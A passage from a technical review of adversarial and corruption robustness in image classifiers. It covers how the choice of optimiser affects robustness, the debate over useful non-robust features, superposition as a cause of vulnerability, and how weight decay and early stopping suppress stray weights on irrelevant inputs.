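Khoury compared SGD with and without momentum, Adam, RMSProp and AdaGrad on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found a less consistent advantage for SGD. Of the 190 models, 108 used ordinary training. Khoury used 88 of these to choose the step sizes and momentum, and the other 20 for the final comparison, one for each combination of optimiser, dataset and type of attack. The remaining 82 models used adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images.

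Khoury chose the settings that made a model most robust on validation images, whereas Ma and colleagues chose the settings with the highest clean accuracy. Robustness was the average accuracy over all perturbation sizes from zero to a maximum, so a model that was never wrong would score 1. The table shows the final scores after ordinary training, with the best in each row in bold.

| Dataset and attack | SGD | SGD with momentum | Adam | RMSProp | AdaGrad |
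|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ2 | **0.49** | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.27 | **0.33** | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.17 | **0.19** |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0.02 | **0.06** | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Khoury concludes that non-adaptive methods consistently produce more robust models, but this depends on including the results from adversarial training. With ordinary training, SGD or SGD with momentum produces the most robust model in two of the four comparisons. The clearest difference in the study favours an adaptive method. Against ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.2 on MNIST, RMSProp's accuracy was 22 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for Adam, the next best optimiser. The linear theory does not predict this, since it associates sign-based methods with robustness to ℓ1 attacks.

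Most of the differences on CIFAR-10 are only 0.01 or 0.02, and with a single final model per combination we cannot tell them from chance. On MNIST, Khoury also tried 24 settings for SGD with momentum, but only 8 for plain SGD and 5 for each adaptive method. More settings give an optimiser more chances to produce a robust model, so the search favoured SGD with momentum, yet RMSProp still did best against ℓ∞ attacks.

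Ma and colleagues found the opposite order on the same dataset. Under ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.1, their RMSProp networks classified 7.3 per cent of MNIST images correctly, and their SGD networks classified 31.5 per cent correctly. Khoury's RMSProp network was three times as accurate as Ma's, even though the attacks were twice as large. The two studies used different networks and different attacks, so tuning may explain only part of the difference. The robustness of networks trained with a given optimiser evidently depends heavily on the rest of the set-up.

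Ma and colleagues measure the robustness of models tuned only for clean accuracy, which is the relevant case for comparing equally accurate models. Khoury measures how robust a model each optimiser can produce when the developer also checks for robustness during tuning. This procedure doesn't keep clean accuracy equal, and because the score includes accuracy at perturbation size zero, a more accurate model has an advantage.

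When a study tunes step size on clean accuracy, several step sizes may give almost the same accuracy but very different robustness, and a few validation images then decide which one represents the optimiser. To separate the effect of the optimiser from that of the step size, a study could report the robustness of every setting whose clean accuracy is within, say, half a point of the best. The robustness ranges for two optimisers might overlap even if their most accurate settings differ widely in robustness.

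### Muon, Adam and SGD on corrupted images and text

Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) included Muon in a newer comparison, *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*. They trained a convolutional network (ResNet-18) and a small vision transformer (ViT-S) on the full ImageNet dataset, then tested both on ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark of 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. Each figure in the table is the percentage of images classified correctly, averaged over three runs.

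| Network and corruption | SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, noise | 23.2 | 19.8 | **24.5** |
| ResNet-18, blur | **27.2** | 24.1 | 27.1 |
| ResNet-18, weather | 37.2 | 33.5 | **37.7** |
| ResNet-18, digital effects | **37.8** | 34.5 | 37.6 |
| ResNet-18, all 15 | 31.9 | 28.5 | **32.2** |
| ViT-S, noise | 47.8 | 54.5 | **55.9** |
| ViT-S, blur | 39.1 | 42.4 | **44.0** |
| ViT-S, weather | 55.9 | 61.2 | **63.4** |
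| ViT-S, digital effects | 53.8 | 58.5 | **60.2** |
| ViT-S, all 15 | 49.2 | 54.1 | **55.8** |

SGD scores 3.4 points higher than Adam on the convolutional network, in line with Ma and colleagues' results, but 4.9 points lower on the transformer. Muon has the highest average on both, though its 0.3-point lead over SGD on the convolutional network is too small to be reliable with three runs.

Ruan and colleagues compared optimisers on corrupted images. They gave each one the same network, data and number of training passes, and tuned it on clean validation accuracy. But they did not match the trained models on clean accuracy or report it, so an optimiser that did better on corrupted images may have suited the network better and done better on clean images too.

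Some details suggest that this explains at least part of the differences. SGD is known to train transformers less effectively than Adam, and the transformer is where it does worse on corrupted images. SGD's lead on the convolutional network is also nearly the same for every family of corruption: 3.4 points for noise, 3.1 for blur, 3.6 for weather and 3.3 for digital effects. Noise adds high frequencies to an image, while blur removes them. If Adam did worse mainly because it put too much weight on high frequencies, we would expect a clearly larger gap for noise than for blur. In relative terms, the gap is somewhat larger for noise, at 17 per cent compared with 13 per cent for blur.

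Ruan and colleagues attribute Muon's advantage to larger margins. Here, the margin is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. In the transformer's last layer, it averages 3.29 for Muon, 3.13 for Adam and 2.74 for SGD. These margins were measured on corrupted data according to the main text, but on clean data according to the appendix. If the appendix is right, Muon is also ahead on clean images, and we cannot tell from the margins whether it is more robust at equal accuracy.

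The paper supports this explanation with a theorem about a simple linear classifier. In the theorem's data, each class has one feature shared with the other classes in its group and one feature of its own. At equal training loss, Muon reaches a larger average margin than Adam, and a larger one than gradient descent unless the loss is extremely small. Comparing at equal loss controls for how well the models fit, but larger weights alone can produce larger gaps between scores.

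A larger margin does not necessarily make the classifier more robust. All three algorithms place the boundary between two classes of the same group halfway between them. If the shared feature and the class's own feature are equally strong, these boundaries are the closest, so the smallest ℓ2 change that flips a prediction is the same for all three.

For text, Ruan and colleagues trained a smaller and a larger language model of GPT-2's design, each with Adam and with Muon. They left out SGD because it does not train such models effectively. They added typing errors to the test text by inserting, dropping, swapping or mistyping letters, and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens (words or parts of words) that would leave a model just as uncertain. The smaller model's perplexity was 39.7 with Adam and 37.9 with Muon, and the larger model's was 33.6 with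 Adam and 31.9 with Muon.

Muon's perplexity is about 5 per cent lower in both cases, but again a lower perplexity on clean text could account for this. Unlike the corruptions in the image experiments, the typing errors change the targets as well as the inputs, because a language model has to predict the same text that it reads. A model can therefore score better by predicting misspelled words more accurately or by being less affected by them in the input.

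### Changing only the random seed

Changing the optimiser also changes the best step size, the speed of training and often the clean accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues avoid this in their stress tests by comparing runs that differ only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

This design can distinguish between two reasons for failure. One is that the wrong behaviour improves accuracy on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they considered cancerous. Any accurate model trained on such data should learn to use the ink, so repeated runs should fail in the same way. The other reason is that the pipeline is underspecified, which is the case if the runs agree on ordinary data but diverge under the stress test. D'Amour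 and colleagues found such divergence in every application they examined, including image classification, medical imaging, language and health records.

In Ruan and colleagues' repeated runs on ImageNet-C, accuracy averaged over all 15 corruptions had a standard deviation between runs of 0.1 to 0.3 points, much less than the gaps between SGD and Adam. For noise alone, the standard deviation reached 0.8 points for the transformer trained with Muon. Averaging over many corruptions can hide differences between runs, because a run that does worse on one corruption may do better on another. Three runs are too few to estimate the spread accurately.

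Training the same model with different random seeds provides the clearest evidence that equally accurate models can differ in their sensitivity to corrupted inputs, but it does not show why. The trained networks may have learned different weights for irrelevant inputs, or they may rely on different useful patterns.

Comparisons between training runs with different random seeds can miss a weakness that all the runs share. Suppose a linear model has 1,000 irrelevant inputs and keeps its random starting weights on them. The damage from noise in these inputs depends on the sum of the 1,000 squared weights, which varies by only about 4.5 per cent from seed to seed. Every run would therefore be almost equally sensitive to this noise, while a model with zero weight on those inputs would not react to it at all. A small spread between seeds is therefore not evidence of robustness, and a large spread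 must have some cause other than the total size of many leftover weights.

### Accuracy under natural shifts

Other evidence suggests that clean accuracy is often a good predictor of performance on new kinds of data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) compared a wide range of models on data from the same source as their training data and on data from a different source. The two accuracies were strongly correlated across architectures, training settings, training-set sizes and lengths of training. This held for new versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and for satellite and wildlife images from WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts that occur in real use, such as a change of location.

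Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the changed data for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for a WILDS dataset of tissue samples from different hospitals. When this correlation is weaker, equally accurate models can differ more in robustness.

The linear analysis may explain the difference between natural shifts and artificial corruptions. In photographs from a new location, neighbouring pixels are still similar, so these images probably also vary little in the directions in which the training images hardly vary. Artificial noise adds variation in those directions. The distinction is not strict, because natural shifts can also change frequencies that were almost constant in the training images, for example when a hospital uses a different scanner or stain.

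The correlation also gives a baseline for comparing optimisers. Ma and colleagues' SGD networks are usually slightly less accurate than the others on clean images and much more accurate on noisy ones, so clean accuracy cannot explain their advantage. A similar comparison for Muon would require the clean accuracies of the same networks.

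## Irrelevant inputs compared with non-robust features

Ma and colleagues' frequency tests do not show why some networks are sensitive to noise in frequencies they don't need. Those frequencies may carry no information about the label, in which case the network's weights on them serve no purpose, or they may help predict the label, in which case putting weight on them could reduce the training loss.

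Adversarial examples are inputs that a model misclassifies after a small, deliberate change. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that they arise from non-robust features, which are patterns that do predict the label but that a small change can reverse.

### Three definitions

Ilyas and colleagues consider two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, shifted and scaled so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

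E[ y·f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted change to each input:

E[ min over permitted Δx of y·f(x + Δx) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second, because the average there is negative. An attacker can then turn evidence for the right class into evidence for the wrong one.

For a linear feature, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, splits this second average into two terms. If f(x) = a·x/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of a·x, then under an ℓ2 limit

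robust usefulness = E[ y·f(x) ] − ε·‖a‖/σ.

A feature's fragility is therefore the size of the permitted change relative to the feature's natural variation. The same ratio determined the damage from nearly irrelevant inputs in linear regression. If an input is always zero, σ is zero and the ratio is undefined. Such an input cannot be scaled to variance 1, so it is not a feature under these definitions.

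### One regression with both kinds of sensitivity

A small regression problem can contain a robust feature, a non-robust feature and an irrelevant input. Let y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let

- x1 = y plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3
- x2 = 0.1·y
- x3 = 0.

Only x2 determines y exactly, so a model with zero error must have a weight of 10 on x2 and a weight of 0 on x1, which would otherwise add noise. Its weight on x3 can be anything. The table gives the risks of four models, calculated with the formula for adversarial risk derived earlier.

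| Weights on x1, x2 and x3 | Standard risk | Adversarial risk at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 10, 10) | 0 | 1.0 |
| (0, 10, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.045 | 0.074 |
| (0.95, 0.5, 0) | 0.041 | 0.071 |

Removing the weight on x3 halves the adversarial risk and leaves the standard risk at 0. Removing the weight on x2 as well, and relying on x1 instead, cuts the adversarial risk by a further factor of almost 7 but raises the standard risk to 0.045. The last row shows that a model that has to withstand this attack should still use x2 a little.

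By the definitions above, x2 has a usefulness of 1 and a robust usefulness of 1 − 10ε, which is zero at ε = 0.1 and negative for larger ε. The noisier x1 has a usefulness of 0.96 and, at ε = 0.1, a robust usefulness of 0.86.

How much accuracy we lose by making a model robust depends on how we measure accuracy. If we use only the sign of the output, the model with weights (1, 0, 0) misclassifies about 4 in 10,000 clean examples. The model with weights (0, 10, 0) classifies every clean example correctly, but a change of just over 0.1 to x2 can flip any of its predictions.

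Ilyas and colleagues analyse a more general version in which each class has a Gaussian distribution, centred at μ for one class and at −μ for the other. If the inputs vary independently within each class, the best classifier weights input i in proportion to μi/σi², where σi² is the input's variance within a class. An input with a small mean can still receive a large weight if it varies very little. x2 is the limiting case, with a mean of 0.1 and no variance. As its variance approaches zero, its weight outgrows all the others. For x3 the formula gives 0/0, so the data do not determine its weight.

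The same distinction applies to Ma and colleagues' three-frequency dataset. The permitted change was 14 times the standard deviation of one relevant frequency and 28 times that of the other. If we extend the definitions to a numerical target, both relevant frequencies are non-robust features at that ε. They account for 125 of the signGD model's adversarial risk of about 143. We could remove only the remaining 18 or so without losing accuracy.

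### When a robust feature does the same work

Without the noise in x1, x1 = y and x2 = 0.1·y, so any weights with w1 + 0.1·w2 = 1 fit perfectly.

| Weights on x1 and x2 | Share of the output that comes from x2 | Adversarial risk at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 10) | 100% | 0.5 |
| (0.909, 0.909) | 9% | 0.0083 |
| (0.990, 0.099) | 1% | 0.0050 |

The feature x2 is still useful, and a change of just over 0.1 can still reverse it. But it is no longer necessary, because x1 − 10·x2 is now always zero, which makes x1 and x2 redundant. The weights (0, 10) equal the minimum-norm solution (0.990, 0.099) plus a large stray weight on that combination. Relying on the non-robust feature is therefore the same here as putting weight on an irrelevant input.

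The training algorithm therefore determines how much the model relies on x2. Starting from zero, gradient descent reaches the weights in the last row, and signGD reaches those in the middle row. Neither comes close to (0, 10), so a trained model can make little use of a non-robust feature even when one is available.

This problem differs from the previous one only in degree. If the noise in x1 has standard deviation ν, ignoring x2 increases the standard risk by ½ν². That increase is 0.045 for ν = 0.3 but 0.00045 for ν = 0.03, which may be too small to detect on a test set.

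Ilyas and colleagues also describe a dataset for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists. Training on this dataset with any standard loss produces an accurate but non-robust classifier, and only training on attacked inputs produces the robust one.

### Learning from images with the wrong labels

The definitions alone do not distinguish a fragile pattern from a weight on an irrelevant input. Goh shows that combining a robust, useful feature with a useless, fragile one produces a feature that counts as useful and non-robust. For example, if x1 = y and x3 is always zero, then x1 + 20·x3 equals y on all the data, but its robust usefulness at ε = 0.1 is about −1. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, argues that the definition is vacuous because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart of this kind that agrees with it on all the data.

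The main experiment of Ilyas and colleagues distinguishes irrelevant inputs from non-robust features better than their definitions do. They first trained an ordinary classifier. For each training image, they then chose a target class, changed the image slightly until the classifier assigned it to that class, and stored the changed image with the target class as its label. To a person, the resulting images look like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. Finally, they trained a new classifier on this set alone and tested it on unmodified images with correct labels.

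They made two versions, one in which the target class was random and one in which it was a fixed function of the true class, so that every dog, for example, might carry the same wrong label. The table gives the percentage of ordinary test images that the new classifiers classified correctly.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, true labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
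| Changed images, random labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Changed images, fixed wrong labels | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. When every image of a class is given the same wrong label, a classifier that learned only the visible content would do even worse, because it would predict that wrong label for ordinary images of the class. The new classifiers must have learned something from the small changes that also helps to classify ordinary images.

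We can repeat the experiment in the regression problem with noise in x1. An attacker targeting the model with weights (0, 10, 0) changes x2 from 0.1·y to −0.1·y and relabels each example as t = −y. In the new data, x1 is −t plus noise and x2 is exactly 0.1·t. A model with zero error again needs weights of 0 on x1 and 10 on x2. This model predicts every clean example correctly, even though every label in its training set was wrong.

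An attack through an irrelevant input has the opposite result. Suppose the only inputs are x1 = y and x3 = 0, and the first model gives them weights of 1 and 20. With ε = 0.2, the attacker changes almost only x3, so the new data have x1 ≈ −t and x3 ≈ 0.2·t. Gradient descent starting from zero then learns a weight of about −0.97 for x1. On clean data x3 is zero again, so the negative weight on x1 makes the new model wrong every time.

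Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) make this argument in *Discussion and Author Responses*, their reply to critics of their original experiment. They describe a classifier with a large weight on an input that does not help to classify natural images. An attacker can exploit that weight, but a new classifier trained on the resulting examples would fail on real data. Stray weights on irrelevant inputs therefore cannot explain the high accuracies in the table, which are good evidence that standard attacks change useful patterns.

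Although the experiment can show that useful non-robust features exist, a failure would not have shown that they don't. For example, if x1 has no noise and the first model has weights (0, 10), the attack still changes a useful feature. But gradient descent then fits the new labels mostly through x1, which is ten times larger than x2, so the new model is wrong on every clean example.

Two commentators found other ways in which a model can learn from such data. With random labels, an attack can add a faint trace of a robust feature of the target class. Goh (2019) shows in *Robust Feature Leakage* that such traces explain at least 23.5 percentage points of a model's 88 per cent accuracy. The version with fixed wrong labels avoids this problem because its robust features still point to the original class.

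Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a model on unaltered images that were all mislabelled, and it still generalised to the original test set. To explain this, Engstrom and colleagues suggest that a moderately accurate model may call a horse on grass a frog because it associates green with frogs, and a new model can learn that association from the wrong label. Wallace's result shows that a model can learn from wrong labels without an attack, but this learning still depends on patterns that vary in ordinary images and predict their labels.

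### Predicting from high frequencies alone

Ma and colleagues' filtering test showed only that networks can do without many frequencies. In the regression without noise, a model can likewise do without x2, even though x2 is enough by itself to determine the target. We have to train a network on high frequencies alone to find out whether they carry information about the label.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, removed the low frequencies from both the training and the test images of ImageNet, leaving patterns so faint that people can hardly see them. The network still classified more than 50 per cent of the images correctly, where guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1 per cent. When they instead removed the high frequencies, leaving simple blobs of colour, accuracy was above 30 per cent. High frequencies in photographs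 are therefore not irrelevant in the strict sense.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, seem to find the opposite. They split CIFAR-10 images into the frequencies inside and outside a given radius in the frequency spectrum, and trained each network on only one of the two parts. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly.

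| Radius of the split | Trained on low frequencies | Trained on high frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7 | 20.0 |
| 8 | 71.5 | 9.2 |
| 12 | 75.2 | 10.0 |
| 16 | 77.1 | 12.8 |

At radii of 8 and above, the networks trained on high frequencies do little better than guessing. But Wang and colleagues tested all these networks on unfiltered images, while Yin and colleagues tested theirs on filtered ones. For a network trained only on high frequencies, low frequencies are irrelevant inputs, and training has not constrained its response to them. Unfiltered images contain these low frequencies, which carry most of the image's energy. The poor results may therefore be due to unconstrained weights, and they do not show that high frequencies are uninformative.

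The evidence is mixed on whether high frequencies are redundant. Yin and colleagues also trained and tested networks on images with the high frequencies filtered out. Accuracy on clean images fell from 96.3 to 92.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 76.2 to 70.8 per cent on ImageNet. The filters kept only about 22 per cent of the frequencies on CIFAR-10 and about 4 per cent on ImageNet, and some of the lost detail would help people recognise the images too. Real images seem to resemble the regression with a little noise in x1, in that low frequencies provide most of the accuracy and high frequencies add some.

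This complicates Ma and colleagues' account, in which the extra sensitivity of networks trained with Adam and RMSProp comes from irrelevant frequencies. The networks may instead rely more on faint patterns that do predict the label. Ma and colleagues mention non-robust features only in an appendix, where they contrast their setting with that of Wei and colleagues (2023), who study sharpness-aware training.

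Wang and colleagues report some evidence against that alternative. They compared five optimisers by how well the trained networks classified the high-frequency part of an image, and only SGD showed a marked tendency to pick up high frequencies. This would mean that the SGD network used predictive high frequencies more than the others did. However, they kept all the other settings from a configuration for Adam, so SGD may have trained poorly. Their measure also differs from Ma and colleagues'. A network can use the information in a frequency band well without being very sensitive to noise in it, and can be sensitive to noise in a band from which it has learned nothing.

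Their result for batch normalisation fits better with the measurements on trained networks. Batch normalisation made their network pick up more information from high frequencies, and it made Ma and colleagues' SGD networks much more sensitive to noise. The extra sensitivity came with higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, which suggests non-robust features more than irrelevant inputs.

Frequency is also an imperfect guide to what an attacker exploits. Yin and colleagues found that attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network spread their changes across the whole spectrum. The changes look high-frequency only when compared with natural images. The network was vulnerable to perturbations at every frequency except perhaps the very lowest, so removing high frequencies does not make a network robust. Several defences that used image compression to remove them had failed.

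Useful non-robust features occur in medical images as well as everyday photographs. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies a similar definition to medical images with several classes. Under this definition, a feature is non-robust if a small perturbation makes it correlate with a different class. Such features generally look like noise to people when isolated from the rest of the image.

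### Attacks that teach nothing

The relabelling experiment shows that standard attacks use real patterns, but other attacks may not. Nakkiran looked for changes that contain no useful pattern but still make one network misclassify an image. He trained a target network on CIFAR-10 and ten more networks of the same design from different random starts. His attack changed an image so that the target network misclassified it while the other ten still classified it correctly.

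He then tested whether a newly trained network would make the same mistake. He repeated the relabelling experiment, moving every image to the next class in the list. The table compares a standard attack with his own. The last two columns show how often a classifier trained on the changed images assigned ordinary test images to their true class and how often to the next class.

| Attack | Fools the target network | Fools a new network | True class | Next class |
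|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The standard attacks reproduce the original finding, although accuracy is lower than in Ilyas and colleagues. Nakkiran's attack is almost as successful against its target, but a new classifier trained on its examples learns nothing useful. That classifier learns to associate the visible content with the shifted labels, as the regression model did after an attack through x3.

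Nakkiran pictures the gradient that an attacker follows as having two parts: one along the directions in which natural images vary, which carries information about the classes, and a random one that points away from those directions. His method is meant to follow only the random part. That part is similar to the leftover starting weights that Melamed and colleagues analyse. Those weights differ between training runs, so attacks that exploit them should not transfer between models.

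However, not all stray weights are random. In the three-frequency problem, signGD moves the irrelevant weight by −4.3 from any starting value, so an attack on one such model would work on others. Two networks can therefore share a weakness without sharing a useful pattern. This weakens the inference by Ilyas and colleagues that attacks transfer because networks share non-robust features. Transfer alone would not support that explanation, but they also found that architectures which learned more from the relabelled images were more vulnerable to attacks made for the original network, and this correlation does support it.

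Nakkiran also built a dataset to show that a network can be fragile when the data contain no fragile pattern. The images are either all white or all black, with a little noise in each pixel, and 10 per cent of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can separate the two kinds of image even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9. A network trained on 10,000 of these images was still robust after one pass through the data. Once it had fitted 99.9 per cent of the labels, it failed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel. The fragility came from fitting wrong labels, the mechanism that Peng and Yang analyse for regression, and not from a non-robust feature or an unused direction.

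In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues accept both results. They argue that repairing the "bugs" in models will not be enough as long as the data also contain predictive patterns that a small change can reverse, and say they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. The two sides agree on most of the facts, and the remaining question is how much bugs and useful features each contribute to the adversarial examples of a given network. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) builds on this distinction by separating adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs" that do not.

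### Whether non-robust features are real

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) accept that non-robust features help a classifier trained on labels, but doubt that these features capture anything important about an image. They built one version of CIFAR-10 that kept mainly robust features and another that kept mainly non-robust ones. On each version, they trained one network with labels and others without labels, by matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches or removing noise. They measured how much the networks trained without labels had learned about the classes by putting a linear classifier on top of each.

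Li and colleagues scored each network by its accuracy relative to one trained in the same way on the original images. The lowest of the four scores was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Attacks transferred well between different architectures trained on labels but poorly between networks trained by different methods. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method.

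This conclusion depends on what counts as real. In the three-input regression, x2 has a variance of 0.01, less than 1 per cent of the total. A method that learns to reconstruct the inputs could ignore x2 with almost no increase in error, although x2 predicts the target perfectly. A low score without labels may therefore mean only that a pattern is faint. Even the score of 0.307 is better than guessing if networks trained on the original images reach at least 33 per cent accuracy. Any pattern that predicts the label is also relevant to the standard risk of a classifier trained on labels, regardless of how other training methods treat it.

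Ilyas and colleagues had reported that ordinary training on images with mainly robust features gives a fairly robust classifier. Li and colleagues also tested such classifiers with AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. The better of two classifiers got only 18.9 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images right under ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5. Li and colleagues infer that features in the data are not the only source of vulnerability. Stray weights could explain some of the rest, although imperfect removal of the non-robust features would also leave the classifiers vulnerable.

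Non-robust features may do harm even without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test images on which robust models do better than standard ones, and presents evidence that non-robust features mislead the standard models. This can happen because a pattern that predicts the label on average can be wrong for a particular photograph. Irrelevant inputs would differ in this respect too, since an input that is zero in every photograph cannot affect any prediction until something disturbs it.

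### Superposition

Both explanations so far depend on whether the inputs vary and whether they predict the label. A third explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. The overlap does little harm when only a few features are active at once, as is usual in ordinary data, but an attacker can activate many of them together.

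Suppose a network has to recognise four classes from four inputs, each of which measures the evidence for one class, but can store only two numbers. It can store x1 − x3 and x2 − x4, using them as the scores for classes 1 and 2 and their negatives as the scores for classes 3 and 4. This works whenever only one input is active. For the input (1, 0, 0, 0), the stored numbers are 1 and 0, and class 1 gets the highest score. If an attacker changes each input by 0.25, to (0.75, 0.25, 0.25, −0.25), both stored numbers become 0.5 and classes 1 and 2 tie, even though the evidence for class 1 is still three times as strong as the next strongest.

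Every input in this example is relevant and is a reliable sign of its class. A network with four stored numbers could compare the inputs directly, and an attacker would then have to change them enough to give another class as much real evidence. Removing this kind of sensitivity therefore requires more capacity inside the network, even if the data contain no fragile pattern.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that vulnerability to adversarial examples rises with the number of features per dimension in small networks, but drew only tentative conclusions about how much this explains in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025) make a stronger case in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained networks to reconstruct 100 features from 20 hidden units and controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature was active. More superposition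 generally made the networks more vulnerable, and training on attacked inputs reduced superposition.

Gorton and Lewis had to measure superposition indirectly in ResNet-18, an image classifier, by training a second network to describe the classifier's internal activity as a combination of a few features at a time. The second network described robust classifiers more accurately, as expected if they have less superposition. In the last group of layers, a strong attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351. Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in a real classifier, so they cannot say how much of its vulnerability superposition causes.

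They also offer another reading of the relabelling experiment, in which the attacks activate interfering combinations of parts of the network that are useful for classification. A new classifier could then learn something real from the changed images even if the data contained no single fragile pattern. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects the two explanations by proposing that networks trained on attacked inputs drop non-robust features because those features raise the loss under attack and interfere with other features, and that dropping them reduces superposition.

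Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested the mechanism in more detail in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In small linear networks, they could calculate the best attack from the overlaps between classes, and attacks found by a standard method had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with it. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. Between separately trained networks, 98 per cent of attacks transferred when correlations in the training data forced the networks into the same arrangement of features, compared with 5 per cent when the inputs were independent.

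Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the final classification. When this layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps between classes predicted the pattern of an attack with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. Clean accuracy was 58.7 per cent with two dimensions and 89.3 per cent with ten, so for these transformers the explanation works best where compression has made the classifier much less accurate. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but do not claim that it is necessary.

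## Training methods that favour the less sensitive solution

In linear regression, starting gradient descent (GD) with all weights at zero keeps weight off irrelevant inputs. GD then reaches the minimum-norm solution, with no extra computation and no loss of accuracy on clean data. Ma and colleagues call this a simple fix, but it does not work for signGD, which adds weight to irrelevant inputs during training.

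Developers can start training with smaller random weights, but not with every weight at zero, because identical neurons receive identical updates and never learn different patterns. Suppose the first-layer weights start with standard deviation β, the data leave g directions unused, and k of the m neurons are active. Melamed and colleagues prove that the gradient in the unused directions is then very unlikely to be longer than β√(2kg/m). In the earlier example with 784 inputs and 32 used dimensions, lowering β from the usual 1/√d to 1/(d√2) reduces the typical length of this gradient from 0.69 to about 0.017, well below the average slope of 0.07 that the network needs to separate the classes.

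Small starting weights don't reduce a model's reliance on non-robust features, so they hardly helped against attacks within the data subspace in Melamed and colleagues' experiment.

### Weight decay

With GD, weight decay is equivalent to adding a penalty of ½λ‖w‖² to the loss, which statisticians call ridge regression. Krogh and Hertz proved in 1991 that weight decay suppresses irrelevant components of the weight vector in a linear network. In regression with independent inputs, the penalised solution is

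wi = wi*·σi²/(σi² + λ).

For an irrelevant input, σi² is zero, so the weight goes to zero for any positive λ and any starting value. There is now only one minimiser, so signGD also ends close to it if its steps are small enough.

The drawback, as Ma and colleagues point out, is a bias in the useful weights. In their three-frequency problem, λ = 0.0001 shrinks these weights from (5, 10) to about (4.95, 9.62). This raises the standard risk from zero to 0.0002, still far below the 0.25 of a model that always outputs zero.

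Weight decay can also be very slow. Each step of gradient descent multiplies an irrelevant weight by 1 − ηλ. At the step size η of 0.01 that Ma and colleagues used, the weight takes about 693,000 steps to halve. A step size of 100 would still be stable in this problem and would halve the weight in 69 steps. But the input with the largest variance limits the step size, and once the step size reaches that limit, only a stronger penalty (a larger λ) speeds up the decay. A weaker penalty causes less bias but takes longer to work.

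For two-layer networks, Melamed and colleagues prove that weight decay shrinks the gradient in unused directions by the same factor, (1 − ηλ)^T after T steps. With a step size η of 0.1, a weight decay λ of 0.0005 and 128 images per step, the leftover weights halve about every 35 passes through CIFAR-10. At that step size, 200 passes would shrink them by about 98 per cent, but most developers reduce the step size during training, which also slows the decay. In a small experiment with 25 points on a plane in three-dimensional space, weight decay turned the network's decision boundary almost perpendicular to the plane, so moving a point off the plane had little effect on its classification.

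A network with small weights can still be sensitive, as the earlier case of 300 perpendicular training examples showed. Ma and colleagues switched weight decay off in their main experiments, so we do not know how much of the gap between SGD and Adam weight decay would have removed.

Stopping GD early has a similar effect to ridge on the relevant weights. If GD starts at zero and takes small steps, the weight on input i after time t (the number of steps times their size) is

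wi = wi*·(1 − e^(−tσi²)),

so inputs that vary little are still underweighted when training stops. *Robust Linear Regression* proves that, for an ℓ2 attack of any size, some point on this path has an adversarial risk at most 1.69 times the lowest that any linear model can reach. If all inputs vary equally, the path contains the best model itself. Early stopping does not remove stray starting weights, however, and it can fail badly when some inputs are much easier to corrupt than others.

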